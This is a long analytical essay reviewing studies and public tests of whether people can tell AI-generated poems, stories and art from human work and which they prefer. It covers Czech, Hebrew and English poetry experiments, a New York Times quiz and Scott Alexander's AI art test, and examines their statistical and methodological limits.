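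Davis's suggestion that more popular poets might have been better received matters more for the ratings. It is plausible, because poets such as Rudyard Kipling and A. E. Housman often wrote with the regular rhyme and clear meaning that readers seem to have liked in ChatGPT's verse. If the same readers rated Kipling above ChatGPT, we would know that they had preferred a type of poem rather than anything specific to AI.

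Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) came closer to a fair comparison in *POEMetric*. They collected 203 human poems in fixed forms, mostly ballads and sonnets, and asked thirty language models to write poems with the same forms and themes. Their main judge, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, gave the human poems an average of 4.22 out of 5 for quality and the best model's poems 3.20. Seven experts rated a sample of 58 poems and broadly supported these results. This suggests that judges can rate human poems higher when both sets are in traditional forms, but the judges recognised some of the human poems, and none of them was a general reader.

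Despite his title, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis agrees with much of what Porter and Machery say. He accepts that the readers had a mistaken idea of what AI poems are like, and he thinks it is "clearly right" that they liked the AI poems for being easier to understand. He says that preferring a cheerful, shallow AI poem to a real one by Whitman may be perfectly reasonable, though he has no doubt that Whitman's is better. He objects mainly to the word "indistinguishable" and the phrase "more human than human".

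### The default style of chatbot verse

Davis looked at one model's answers to one kind of prompt. For *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), Walsh, Preus and Gronski studied 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 24 forms and styles and about 40 subjects. They compared these with about 3,700 poems from the websites of two American poetry organisations. Their figures for metre come from a smaller sample they checked by hand.

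| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas that have four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Poems mainly in iambic metre (unstressed syllable, then stressed) | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

The models also said "we" more often than human poets and reused a small set of words. At least one of "embrace", "grace", "dance" and "dreams" appeared in 87% of the GPT-3.5 poems, and "echo" or "whisper" appeared in 75% of the GPT-4 poems. Walsh and colleagues call the rhymed, iambic four-line stanza the models' "default" mode. When they asked GPT-4 for a limerick, which normally has five lines, it once produced five four-line stanzas.

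The human poems in this comparison tend to be prestigious work. Song lyrics or greeting-card verse might look much more like ChatGPT's poems. Walsh and colleagues noticed that naming an author in the prompt seemed to make the results more varied, but the poems Davis and Sawicki studied suggest a name alone leaves most of the default style unchanged.

### Do newer models still write this way?

*Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) examined 15,018 poems by nine models from several companies. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95% of the poems rhymed, a higher share than in any historical period in the study. The share was between 84% and 91% in the three centuries before the late 1800s, and 4% among postwar poets. ChatGPT's verse therefore looks like poetry to people whose idea of a poem comes from older work, while much recent human poetry doesn't.

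Prompts meant to produce unrhymed poems still gave rhyming ones 53% of the time, with rates ranging from 25% for Meta's Llama to 88% for Google's Gemini Pro. Some of these prompts asked for blank verse or Whitman's style, so a model could fail because it didn't associate either with unrhymed verse. In *TrochAIc*, Glaser (2025) likewise reports that language models keep rhyming when asked not to, and compares even advanced ones to the "uninventive" poets of the 1890s.

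By 2025, some models followed instructions about form better, but not reliably. In the tests by Li and colleagues, weaker models wrote ballads rhymed ABAB when the prompt specified ABCB, where only the second and fourth lines rhyme. The best model's accuracy was only 0.50 when a program checked metre and rhyme. The models used a more varied vocabulary within each poem than the human poets did.

That variety disappears when one reads many poems together. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with sixteen publicly downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's downloadable models opened 7.9% of theirs with "in the hush", which also appears in GPT-4o's bee poem.

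The models repeat rhymes despite using a wide range of words. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed nearly 3,800 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was about 12%. The collections differ greatly in size and content, so the comparison is rough. Matthews and Hamilton did not measure metre or stanza form, so their results show that these models still use the stock vocabulary, but not whether they still use the four-line stanza.

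There is less evidence on still newer models. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) used five simple measures of form to separate human poems from machine ones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, the method scored 96.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 82.7 for Google's Gemini 3. The models' Korean poems evidently still had recognisable patterns of form, though the patterns may not be the same in English.

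None of these studies measured stanzas and metre in English poems by the leading models of 2026. At least one example suggests that such models can leave their default style when pushed. In March 2026, for *Human Perception at a Red Light*, a writer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to rewrite a human poem under strict formal constraints. The model chose a sonnet, an alliterative version and a split-screen poem with a human side and a machine side. The writer, who went through several rounds of criticism with the model, thought the rewrites were better than the original but that the gains were "mostly local".

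## Later tests: other languages, newer models and a newspaper quiz

Porter and Machery used only English poems and an OpenAI model that was already outdated in 2024. Later tests have tried newer models and other languages. None of those described here repeats the 2024 rating experiment with more poems, which would be the most direct check. Readers in these tests still mostly fail to tell AI poems from human ones, but there is less evidence about which they prefer. A Czech experiment again found a preference for AI work, but two other academic tests, in Hebrew and English, asked readers only about the poems' origin.

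### Czech stanzas by GPT-4.5

Czech typically makes up less than 1% of language models' training text, so they might write worse poetry in Czech than in English. Marklová and colleagues, most of them at Charles University in Prague, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview.

The researchers cut existing Czech poems at a natural break, gave GPT-4.5 the first part and asked it for one more stanza. They compared its unedited stanza with the poet's own next one, for a total of sixteen pairs. They wanted the kind of text that people are likely to put online in large quantities with little effort, rather than the best poetry the model could produce.

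Half of the test used contemporary poems by acclaimed and emerging poets, mostly free verse, from the magazine *Psí víno*. The other half used nonsense verse by the prominent Czech poets Emanuel Frynta, Josef Kainar and T. R. Field. One of Field's poems is a kind of prayer made almost entirely of invented Slavic-sounding words. GPT-4.5's continuation mixed invented words with real Slovak ones and had none of the features of a prayer.

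The 126 readers were university students and the researchers' friends and acquaintances, with an average age of 26. About 62% read poetry rarely or never, and eight were professionals, such as literature teachers or editors. Each reader judged sixteen stanzas but never saw both stanzas of a pair. They first guessed whether a human or AI had written each stanza, then rated it on five-point scales from "no" to "yes".

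Readers guessed correctly 45.8% of the time, close to the 46.6% in Porter and Machery's study. The 95% confidence interval, from 43.3% to 48.3%, is entirely below 50%, although Marklová and colleagues describe the result as chance level. Readers were right 51.4% of the time for nonsense verse, which is consistent with guessing, but only 40.2% for modern verse, so there they were noticing a real difference between the human and AI poems and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

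The ratings suggest what they noticed. The averages below appear to be on a scale from 0 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Quality | Modern, human | Modern, GPT-4.5 | Nonsense, human | Nonsense, GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 1.61 | 2.49 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Serious | 1.63 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| Imaginative | 1.78 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| Playful | 1.64 | 1.86 | 2.56 | 2.40 |
| Rhymes | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.54 |

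GPT-4.5's nonsense stanzas scored about the same as the originals. Readers found its modern stanzas much more meaningful and serious than the poets' own, and these stanzas often rhymed where the originals didn't. In a free-verse poem by Maria Iljašenko, for example, two old acquaintances meet among tanks of glowing jellyfish, and dead jellyfish may allude to a war memorial outside. GPT-4.5 continued the poem in rhyme, with time stopping as one person looks into the other's eyes. Marklová and colleagues compare the rhyme pattern to that of clichéd romantic poetry.

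Heuser and Glaser found the same tendency to rhyme in English. The Czech ratings also fit Porter and Machery's idea that general readers prefer poems they can follow and assume a person wrote them.

Readers liked GPT-4.5's stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on average against 1.4 for the poets' stanzas. If the scale runs from 0 to 4, a 2 means "I can't decide", so on average readers were neutral about the AI stanzas and mildly disliked the human ones.

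The gap was wider between stanzas that readers took for human, which averaged 2.3, and those they took for AI, which averaged 1.0. Marklová and colleagues conclude that "bias regarding authorship, rather than authorship itself, drives evaluation", but their figures don't support this. Readers identified authorship correctly 45.8% of the time. Assuming they saw equal numbers of AI and human stanzas, they called GPT-4.5's stanzas human about 8 percentage points more often than the poets' (1 − 2 × 0.458). Even if believing a stanza was human added the full 1.3 points to its rating, mistaken beliefs would explain only about 0.1 points of GPT-4.5's 0.6-point lead. As in Porter and Machery's data, most of the preference must come from the text itself.

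The Czech readers guessed who wrote each poem before rating it, while Porter and Machery's uninformed readers rated first. In both studies, liking a poem was associated with believing a human wrote it, so the link doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which causes the other.

Neither reading habits nor a background in poetry made a measurable difference to accuracy, and confident guesses were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Only eight of the 126 readers were professionals, so these results are little evidence about experts. In an earlier pilot by the same researchers, many literature students also failed to tell the two kinds of poem apart.

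The Czech test improves on the 2024 rating experiment by using 32 texts instead of ten and by having each AI stanza continue the same poem as its human counterpart. But readers judged stanzas, not whole poems. A stanza from the middle of a free-verse poem may be obscure without what came before it, while a rhymed stanza about love needs less context. Showing stanzas alone may therefore have hurt the human poets' work more than GPT-4.5's.

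The researchers' main statistical model also allows for differences between readers but not between stanzas, so it probably overstates how confidently we can extend the results to other Czech poems.

### A Hebrew poet made with GPT-4

In *Creating a digital poet*, fifty readers judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to be human. These AI poems had taken much more human effort to produce. Vered Tohar, a literary scholar, and Amir Leshem had spent seven months running a Hebrew poetry workshop with GPT-4. In each session they introduced a principle of poetry, asked for poems that followed it, criticised the drafts and requested revisions. GPT-4 then summarised the principle for later sessions. They did not retrain the model, so it could use earlier lessons only through the text they gave it.

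GPT-4 wrote coherent free verse in the style of contemporary Hebrew poets, but Tohar and Leshem could not get it to sustain regular rhyme and metre. The poems in the test therefore lacked regular rhyme, the most obvious sign of chatbot verse.

After the workshop, GPT-4 wrote 30 poems with no further instructions about style. The researchers chose 18 of them to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, but they don't say they were looking for the best poems. They compared these with 20 poems of similar length by established poets. A reader recorded the poems, so participants may have heard them instead of reading them, which would have hidden line breaks and punctuation.

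Participants were right 51% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 44.8% to 57.2%). That range includes the 46.6% Porter and Machery found, so the test was too small to rule out their finding that people were wrong slightly more often than right.

The test measured only guesses about origin, so it can't confirm or contradict the preference for AI poems. It is also weak evidence about expert judgment. The participants, whom Tohar and colleagues describe as experts, were humanities students and graduates, who may have had no special training in poetry.

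E-vrit, a commercial publisher, later released a collection of the model's poems under the pen name Naomi Efron, which GPT-4 had chosen. The publisher found the poems worth releasing, perhaps partly for their novelty, but their publication does not show how readers would rate them against other Hebrew poetry.

### Sixteen judges and three downloadable models

In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues compared AI poems with the work of less established writers. They collected 1,513 English poems by eleven poets from social media, open literary websites and the poets' own archives. Three models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 3-32B) then wrote imitations. Each prompt contained two poems by the poet being imitated and a theme such as love or heartbreak.

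Sixteen people with some knowledge of English poetry and AI writing each judged twenty poems, making 240 judgments of AI poems and 80 of human ones. They were right 44.69% of the time, correctly identifying 45.4% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human poems. They therefore called the AI poems human about 12 percentage points more often than they did the human poems, erring in the same direction as the participants in Porter and Machery's study.

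Three-quarters of the poems were AI-generated, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 75%. The separate figures for AI and human poems avoid this problem, but the human figure comes from only 80 judgments. Even if all 320 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy would run from about 39% to 50%, so the judges may have been guessing.

More seriously, the survey didn't ask judges for an overall verdict on each poem. They rated how likely it was to be AI-generated on five criteria: clarity, literary devices, punctuation, grammar and originality. The reported verdicts must somehow come from these ratings. Biswas and colleagues admit that they should also have asked for an overall label.

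Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Two people judging the same poem agreed only 35.71% of the time, although two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The text gives an error rate of 83.33% for human poems, while the results table gives 57.50%. Given these problems and the small panel, the study adds little to the evidence that readers mistake AI poems for human ones.

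In a second experiment, Gemma 4-31B, a Google language model, judged far more poems. It classified 90% of 5,970 correctly without any training on them. Always answering "AI" would have scored about 75%. When Gemma correctly identified an AI poem, the reason it gave most often was a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme. For human poems, it was non-standard grammar, spelling or texting abbreviations. Like Davis's rule for the ChatGPT poems, Gemma could find differences that the human judges missed or misinterpreted.

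### The New York Times quiz

A *New York Times* quiz that asked readers which passages they liked better drew far more participants than any of these experiments. Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published the quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", on March 9, 2026, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material*. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took it and 54% preferred the AI passages.

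The quiz had five pairs of short passages. Ludditus's *I might not be human, after all* lists their labels as literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Carl Sagan. According to the quiz's introduction, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the journalists asked an AI to choose an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version in its own voice. *AI or Humans* (mleddy, 2026) identifies the AI as Anthropic's Claude.

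Claude therefore chose the human passages that its own writing was compared with. A passage that a model picks as strong writing may not appeal to readers who see only a few lines of it. The blogger mleddy thought some of the human samples weren't especially good. He also thought any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them at once, which could have helped the human side.

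If 54% is the share of people who preferred AI, the margin of sampling error with 86,000 people is about a third of a percentage point either way. But the quiz used only a small number of texts, and having many readers doesn't make up for that. The same limitation applies to Porter and Machery's ten poems.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI won 70%, 62%, 54%, 46% and 38% of the votes in the five pairs, which averages 54%. If the journalists had replaced the first pair with one where AI won 45%, the average would have been 49% and the headline would have been that readers prefer human writing.

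The choice of works can add a lot of uncertainty even when a test includes many of them. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which more than 9,000 people judged fifty pictures, ten times the number of items in the *Times* quiz. The standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points when they allowed for variation between pictures as well as between people.

We can also learn almost nothing about poetry from the overall figure. If AI had won only 30% of the votes in the poetry pair and 60% in each of the other four, the average would still be 54%.

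It isn't clear what the 54% measures. SmarterX describes it as a share of people, which could mean those who chose AI in at least three of the five pairs. If so, AI's share of all choices could have been closer to 52%, assuming it had the same chance of winning in every pair. If 54% is the share of all choices, people chose AI an average of 2.7 times out of five.

Quiz-takers also chose to take part, and they knew that each pair contained one AI passage. The introduction told them that many readers in blind tests had preferred AI writing. The instructions asked them to pick the passage they liked more and ignore how it might have been written, but not everyone did.

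In *AI and beauty*, Wageman describes letting a guess about authorship override her preference. An English teacher of eight years, she preferred the plainer passage in the first pair, in which a boy asks his grandfather about a church. She was fairly sure it was the AI's, so she voted for McCarthy's. She then spent the other questions trying to work out which passages were AI-generated, until she lost patience and clicked "haphazardly". The Cobb County Courier's writer reported getting "60 percent right", as if the task had been to identify the AI-generated passages.

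The quiz encouraged this confusion. Its closing message, as quoted in *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, told people who preferred the human passages that they were either sharply attuned to great writing or "a lucky guesser", even though a preference isn't a guess. If many people voted for whichever passage they thought was human, the 54% reflects their guesses as well as their taste.

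Readers disagreed about a difficult sentence from McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone." The quiz gave it as an example of a clunky phrase. Wageman also stumbled over it, since nobody speaks like that, but the LessWrong writer thought it was perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz.

This kind of difficulty probably puts readers off more in short excerpts, because they have little reason to work through a hard sentence when the passage will soon be over. FlowingData points out that short passages also don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now, though we can't tell from the quiz whether that is true.

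There is also no sign that the journalists screened out careless answers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared trained and general readers, required written reasons for every choice and used timestamps to exclude people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence had run a similar public test on his blog in August 2025. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the test used eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by well-known authors. The 964 voters could not reliably tell which were which, and they preferred the AI stories. Lawrence (2025) explained in the comments on his results that he had not revealed which author wrote which story because he did not want to embarrass those who scored below the AI. One commenter had voted after each story but changed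 their guesses after reading all eight, and worried that others had done the same. Four stories on each side are again too few to support a general claim about AI fiction.

### Short stories at Villanova University

The Villanova experiments also used short stories, but with random assignment. For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,498 adults each read a story by a human or by ChatGPT, and told half of them that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories as higher in quality and more absorbing, and they rated any story higher if they believed a human had written it. Another 905 adults read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. These numbers come from the preprint's abstract.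 Press reports in August 2026, when the study appeared in a journal, gave different totals, with 1,682 participants in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) and nearly 2,000 in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The preference again depends on very few texts, only three stories of each kind according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The preference was also not measured blind, because every reader was told that either a human or ChatGPT had written the story, but the labels were false half the time, so they should not have favoured either side.

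### The tests side by side

| Test | AI work | Readers | Human comparison | Origin result | Preference result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marklová and colleagues | 16 Czech stanzas by GPT-4.5 Preview | 126, mostly students | The poets' own next stanzas | 45.8% correct | AI 2.0, human 1.4 |
| *Creating a digital poet* | 18 Hebrew poems by GPT-4 | 50 humanities students and graduates | 20 poems by established poets | 51% correct | Not measured |
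| Biswas and colleagues | English poems by three downloadable models | 16 with some knowledge of poetry | Poems by eleven mostly online authors | 44.69% correct | Not measured |
| *New York Times* quiz | 5 passages by Claude, one a poem | More than 86,000 volunteers | Passages chosen by Claude | Not measured | 54% preferred AI |
| Lawrence | 4 very short fantasy stories | 964 volunteers | 4 stories by well-known authors | Not reliably correct | AI preferred |
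| *Bot or not* | 3 short stories by ChatGPT | 1,498 for ratings, 905 for guesses | 3 human-written stories | About chance | AI rated higher |

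## Fifty pictures and 11,000 viewers: Scott Alexander's AI art test

In October 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to sort fifty pictures into human and AI work and then name their favourite. About 11,000 people took part, and they sorted the pictures a little better than chance. The two pictures most often named as favourite were both AI-generated. Alexander concluded in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that most people slightly preferred the AI art. His evidence is much weaker than the poetry ratings, because the vote could easily have come out the same way if viewers had no preference.

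### How Alexander chose the pictures

Alexander planned to use five human and five AI pictures in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. Readers sent so many good AI pictures that he raised the total from forty to fifty. His answer key lists 24 human pictures and 26 AI ones. Seventeen of the human pictures are by established artists, including Mantegna, Ingres, Gauguin, Klee, Miró, Basquiat, David Hockney and Kara Walker. The other seven are digital or anime-style illustrations.

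Some pictures that circulate online as human art are AI-generated. Alexander told commenters on Astral Codex Ten that, to keep these out of the test, he had used famous artists, works from before 2018, and digital artists who had posted their preliminary sketches.

Most of the AI pictures came from volunteers among Alexander's readers. Two of them, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, made 17 of the 26. The volunteers sent in pictures they thought were good, and Alexander then chose among those. Porter and Machery, by contrast, took the first five poems ChatGPT produced for each poet.

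Alexander also followed several rules meant to remove easy clues. His instructions to viewers, reproduced on the blog Coagulopath, add two more rules. The table shows how each rule likely affected the guesses and the vote for a favourite.

| Rule | Effect on guessing | Likely effect on the favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out AI pictures with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar faults | Harder, because these are well-known signs of AI | Helps AI, since viewers never see its failures |
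| Leave out most AI pictures in the familiar style of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or in styles that humans would struggle to copy | Harder | Probably helps AI, because many people are tired of the DALL-E style |
| Leave out human pictures with text, tangled poses or pop art's clean, repeated images | Harder, because AI did these things badly | May help AI, since human artists lose some of their strengths |
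| Choose prestigious human works that have lasted | Easier for anyone who recognises one | Helps the human side, if viewers share the critics' taste |
| Crop some pictures of both kinds into unusual shapes | Harder, because the shape no longer gives AI away | Unclear, though cropping can spoil a composition |
| Ask viewers not to zoom in | Harder, because small errors stay hidden | Probably helps AI |

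Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, says Alexander "stacked the deck". Viewers had to separate the AI pictures that looked most human from the human pictures that looked most like AI. Alexander largely concedes this. He says the test shows how hard it is to spot AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, and that real life usually offers other clues. The scores therefore don't measure how often people would recognise the AI pictures they come across online, many of which have obvious faults.

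One commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared the test to a blind tasting of the best Californian wines against the best French ones. Such a tasting can refute the claim that only French wine is any good, but it can't show how the average bottles compare. The same seems true of Alexander's test, given how he chose the pictures.

He didn't always manage to follow his rules. One human picture showed accurate symbols from the game Warhammer, so people who knew the game could tell that a human had made it, and at least one picture made with DALL-E stayed in the set.

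### Sorting by style

The median score was 60%, and the mean was 60.6%. Slightly more than half the pictures were AI-generated, so a viewer who always answered "AI" would have scored 52%. The typical viewer did about as well as someone who knew ten of the fifty answers and tossed a coin for the other forty.

Alexander had warned viewers not to assume that everything resembling an oil painting was human or that everything digital was AI, but many seem to have done so anyway. He estimates that in an even mix of human and AI pictures, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century ones human but only 31% of the digital ones. Most viewers called every Impressionist picture human except Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny*, the only one a human had painted.

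Porter and Machery's poetry readers, by contrast, scored slightly below chance because they noticed a real difference between the human and AI poems but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Alexander had roughly balanced the styles of the human and AI pictures, so style was almost no help in identifying the maker. Relying on style would pull a viewer's score towards 50% but not below it, and viewers who also noticed a few real signs of AI could still score 60%.

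Of the human pictures, viewers most often mistook Mitchell Stuart's digital image of a giant Victorian ship for AI. The AI picture they most often took for human was Galler's Paris street scene. A commenter later noticed that its traffic keeps to the left and includes a red London-style bus.

Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* has Greek letters on its temple that spell Homer's name but look like gibberish to people who don't read Greek. Alexander kept the painting in the test to see how many people this would fool, and 60% called it AI. The letters may not have misled all of them, since viewers without that clue also made many mistakes.

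Some people tried to guess how devious Alexander had been. One commenter considered both whether a picture looked real and what Alexander wanted people to think, and the two methods gave almost opposite answers. A viewer who tries to guess Alexander's intent can recognise an AI picture and still answer incorrectly.

On average, 40% of viewers mistook each AI picture for human work, which Alexander says easily passes a 30% standard set by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. A commenter objected that the 30% figure was only Turing's prediction of how often computers would fool people in a five-minute conversation by 2000. The comparison with Turing's test is also loose because viewers could not question the pictures' makers.

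### Did viewers prefer the AI pictures?

The *AI Art Turing Test* form had one preference question, at the end: "Which picture is your favorite?" The most popular choice was Galler's Impressionist-style AI picture of a riverside café. Six of the top ten were AI pictures, including the top two.

This is only weak evidence that viewers preferred AI pictures, because AI made 26 of the fifty. If popularity didn't depend on whether a human or AI made the picture, the top ten would be like a random draw, and about five of them would usually be AI work. Six or more would be AI in about 42% of draws. The top two would both be AI in about 27% of draws (26/50 × 25/49). Both things would happen together in about 17%.

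Researchers usually want a result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. Eight AI pictures in the top ten would have just met that standard.

The top ten can't rule out a preference for human art either. If each human picture had twice the odds of an AI picture of reaching the top ten, six or more AI pictures would still get there about 11% of the time.

Alexander's ranking is nowhere near as lopsided as that of Porter and Machery's ten poems, where AI took all of the top five places.

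#### The Impressionist pictures

Alexander suggests that people may have been voting for Impressionism. Most of the most popular AI pictures were in that style, and the set happened to include only one human Impressionist painting. When he removes all the Impressionist pictures, human pictures take the top two places, an AI picture comes third, and the number of AI pictures in the top ten falls to four.

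Four out of ten is about what you would expect if it made no difference whether a human or AI made the picture. Even if as many as ten of the AI pictures were Impressionist, AI would have made 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%.

He counters that people didn't much like the real Impressionist painting. But Gauguin painted it in 1882, years before the Tahitian pictures that made him famous, and one unpopular painting is weak evidence about a whole movement. A commenter noted that the set contained no Monet or Van Gogh, so people who love those painters could vote only for imitations. Read thinks Galler's café clearly drew on Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night*. Including that painting would have allowed a more direct comparison, although many viewers would have recognised it.

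In AI's favour, two of its Impressionist pictures finished first and second, even though fans of Impressionism had several AI pictures to choose from and must have divided their votes.

#### What a vote for one favourite can measure

Each viewer could choose only one picture, so the ranking doesn't measure how much people liked the AI pictures on average. A picture that 5% of viewers love and everyone else dislikes would beat one that nearly everyone ranks second. An even split among the fifty pictures would give each 2% of the votes, so the café could have won with only slightly more. Alexander's post gives the order of the favourites but not their shares of the vote.

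We also can't tell from the order which side got more votes in total. The forty pictures outside the top ten, twenty human and twenty AI, may have received a large part of the vote. Adding up all the votes for each side would use much more of the data, though the answer would still depend on which fifty pictures Alexander picked.

Smaller faults also affected the vote. Alexander was late in adding Marie-Denise Villers's portrait of a girl in white, so only about half of the viewers saw it. Some commenters found that the form gave the Paris street scene different names in different places, and one left a question blank because of this.

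#### Liking and guessing

Viewers named their favourite only after guessing whether each of the fifty pictures was made by a human or by AI. People who didn't want to vote for a machine could therefore have avoided the pictures they took for AI. The two winners were Impressionist pictures that most viewers thought were made by humans, while the Gauguin, which most took for AI, was unpopular. As with the poems, we can't tell whether people's guesses about who made a work affected how much they liked it, or the other way round.

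Read's 2026 essay *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* argues that tests like this often measure people's guesses more than their preferences, because people guess the maker from the style and then prefer whatever they think is human. Mistaken beliefs about who wrote the poems explain only a small part of the gap in their ratings. A list of ten favourite pictures doesn't allow the same calculation. But at least one viewer, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, chose an AI picture of a Mediterranean town despite being fairly sure that it was AI work.

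#### The people who hated AI art

Before the results came out, 43% of viewers said they had a positive opinion of AI art on a purely artistic level, 24% a neutral one and 33% a negative one. Among the 1,278 viewers who gave it the lowest possible score, about 12% of the total, the top two pictures were also AI-generated. Landymore made this finding the headline of a news report, *Even People Who Hate AI Art Appear to Actually Prefer AI Art*.

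But only five of this group's top ten were AI pictures, slightly less than AI's 52% share of the set. A random draw of ten would include at least five AI pictures about 69% of the time. So people who said they hated AI art did not reliably avoid it when they didn't know what it was, but this result doesn't show that they preferred it.

Alexander offers a charitable explanation for why people who said they hated AI art still voted for AI pictures. They may have meant the many careless pictures in the DALL-E style, which he had mostly kept out of the test. They could dislike nearly all the AI art they see and still enjoy the best of it.

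Read similarly doesn't think the overall vote proved that people prefer AI art, but he thinks they probably do, for reasons to do with popular taste.

### Artists were better at spotting AI

Alexander reports average scores for several groups of viewers.

| Group | Average score | Pictures right out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All viewers | 60% | 30 |
| People who hated AI art | 64% | 32 |
| Professional artists | 66% | 33 |
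| Professional artists who hated AI art | 68% | 34 |

Five people classified 49 of the 50 pictures correctly. Luck can't explain this, because someone with a 60% chance of being right about each picture would score that high only about once in 3.6 billion attempts. A few people must have been very good at the task, already known many of the pictures, or seen the answers, which Alexander had posted in the comments with a warning not to look.

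Professional artists identified only three more pictures correctly than the average viewer. If viewers knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, an artist would have known sixteen answers and the average viewer ten. Porter and Machery found no such advantage among readers with more experience of poetry, but few of those readers were experts.

#### Ilzo and the ancient gate

Alexander's explanation for the artists' advantage comes from a friend who makes digital art as a hobby under the name Ilzo. She tried an early version of the test and identified AI pictures that he had thought were well disguised. One was *Ancient Gate*, a picture of a ruined stone gateway by the AI artist Piotr Binkowski, which Alexander particularly liked.

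Ilzo said that in real pictures "the details have logic to them", but that the details of the gate had none. Its red and blue paint was supposed to look worn, but she couldn't tell what it would have looked like new, except perhaps a pile of shipping containers. The ornaments were not worn-down versions of anything. Three disks that should have matched differed in size and colour. The left column had a sort of doorway with a massive top, while the right one had two and a half arches that trailed off.

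She said human artists also skip details, but they do it by being vague, so nobody is tempted to look closer. Viewers are drawn to look closer at the AI picture and are then disappointed. She thinks this is why AI art bothers artists more than it bothers other people, who find it attractive because they don't examine it as closely.

Coagulopath's writer, who reports getting 44 of the fifty right, noticed similar faults. He saw steps leading nowhere in *Ancient Gate* and thought the stonework looked like Lego. In the winning café picture, he saw tables and chairs overlapping or standing inside one another, and plants growing inside the window frames.

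But illogical details are not a reliable sign of AI. The same writer judged Charles-François Daubigny's 1863 painting *Banks of the Oise at Auvers* to be AI because of mistakes in the reflections. A few viewers insisted that Savoldo's sixteenth-century painting of the dead Christ was AI because its anatomy was so bad. One commenter had been sure that *Ancient Gate* was made by a human because of its symmetry and consistency, which Ilzo found lacking.

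#### Detection is not taste

The scores fit Ilzo's account, as Alexander says, but they could also have other explanations. Professional artists are more likely to recognise a Klee or a Mantegna. An artist who recognised six more paintings than the average viewer, and would otherwise have guessed at random, would get three more right on average, which is the whole difference in scores. The form asked viewers how many of the pictures they had already seen, so Alexander could have checked this, but his post doesn't report a comparison.

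People could also raise their scores by leaving pictures blank. *AI Art Turing Test* (2024), a later web version, points out that Alexander's scores left out skipped pictures. One commenter on the original test had skipped nine, mostly abstract ones. A viewer who got 27 of the other 41 right would score 66%, the same as the professional artists, but guessing at random on the missing nine would lower this to about 63%. There's no sign that artists skipped more pictures than other people, but the effect could be as large as some of the differences in the table.

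Even if artists are better at spotting AI pictures, their scores don't show which pictures they liked. Comparing professional artists' favourites with everyone else's would be better evidence about taste, but Alexander doesn't report that comparison.

Sumner argues in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art* that failing to spot an imitation doesn't make it as good as the original. Art experts once accepted Han van Meegeren's forgeries as early Vermeers. Sumner, who calls himself a mediocre critic, finds the forgeries easy to tell from real Vermeers today and thinks they are inferior even to one of Vermeer's weakest paintings.

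### Large paintings as small image files

Read's other main objection is that the test compared AI pictures with compressed image files of photographs of paintings, rather than with the paintings themselves. The real *Apotheosis of Homer* measures roughly 12 by 16 feet and hangs in the Louvre, but viewers saw it at the size of a laptop or phone screen. Scale, texture and brushwork affect how people respond to a painting. The AI pictures lost much less on a screen because they were created as image files.

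Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much this matters. One asked whether anything would change if high-quality prints of the AI pictures hung beside the real paintings. Another replied that even a very good print is easy to tell from an oil painting in person, because prints lack the surface of paint. The first commenter accepted this but doubted that most people enjoy that surface much.

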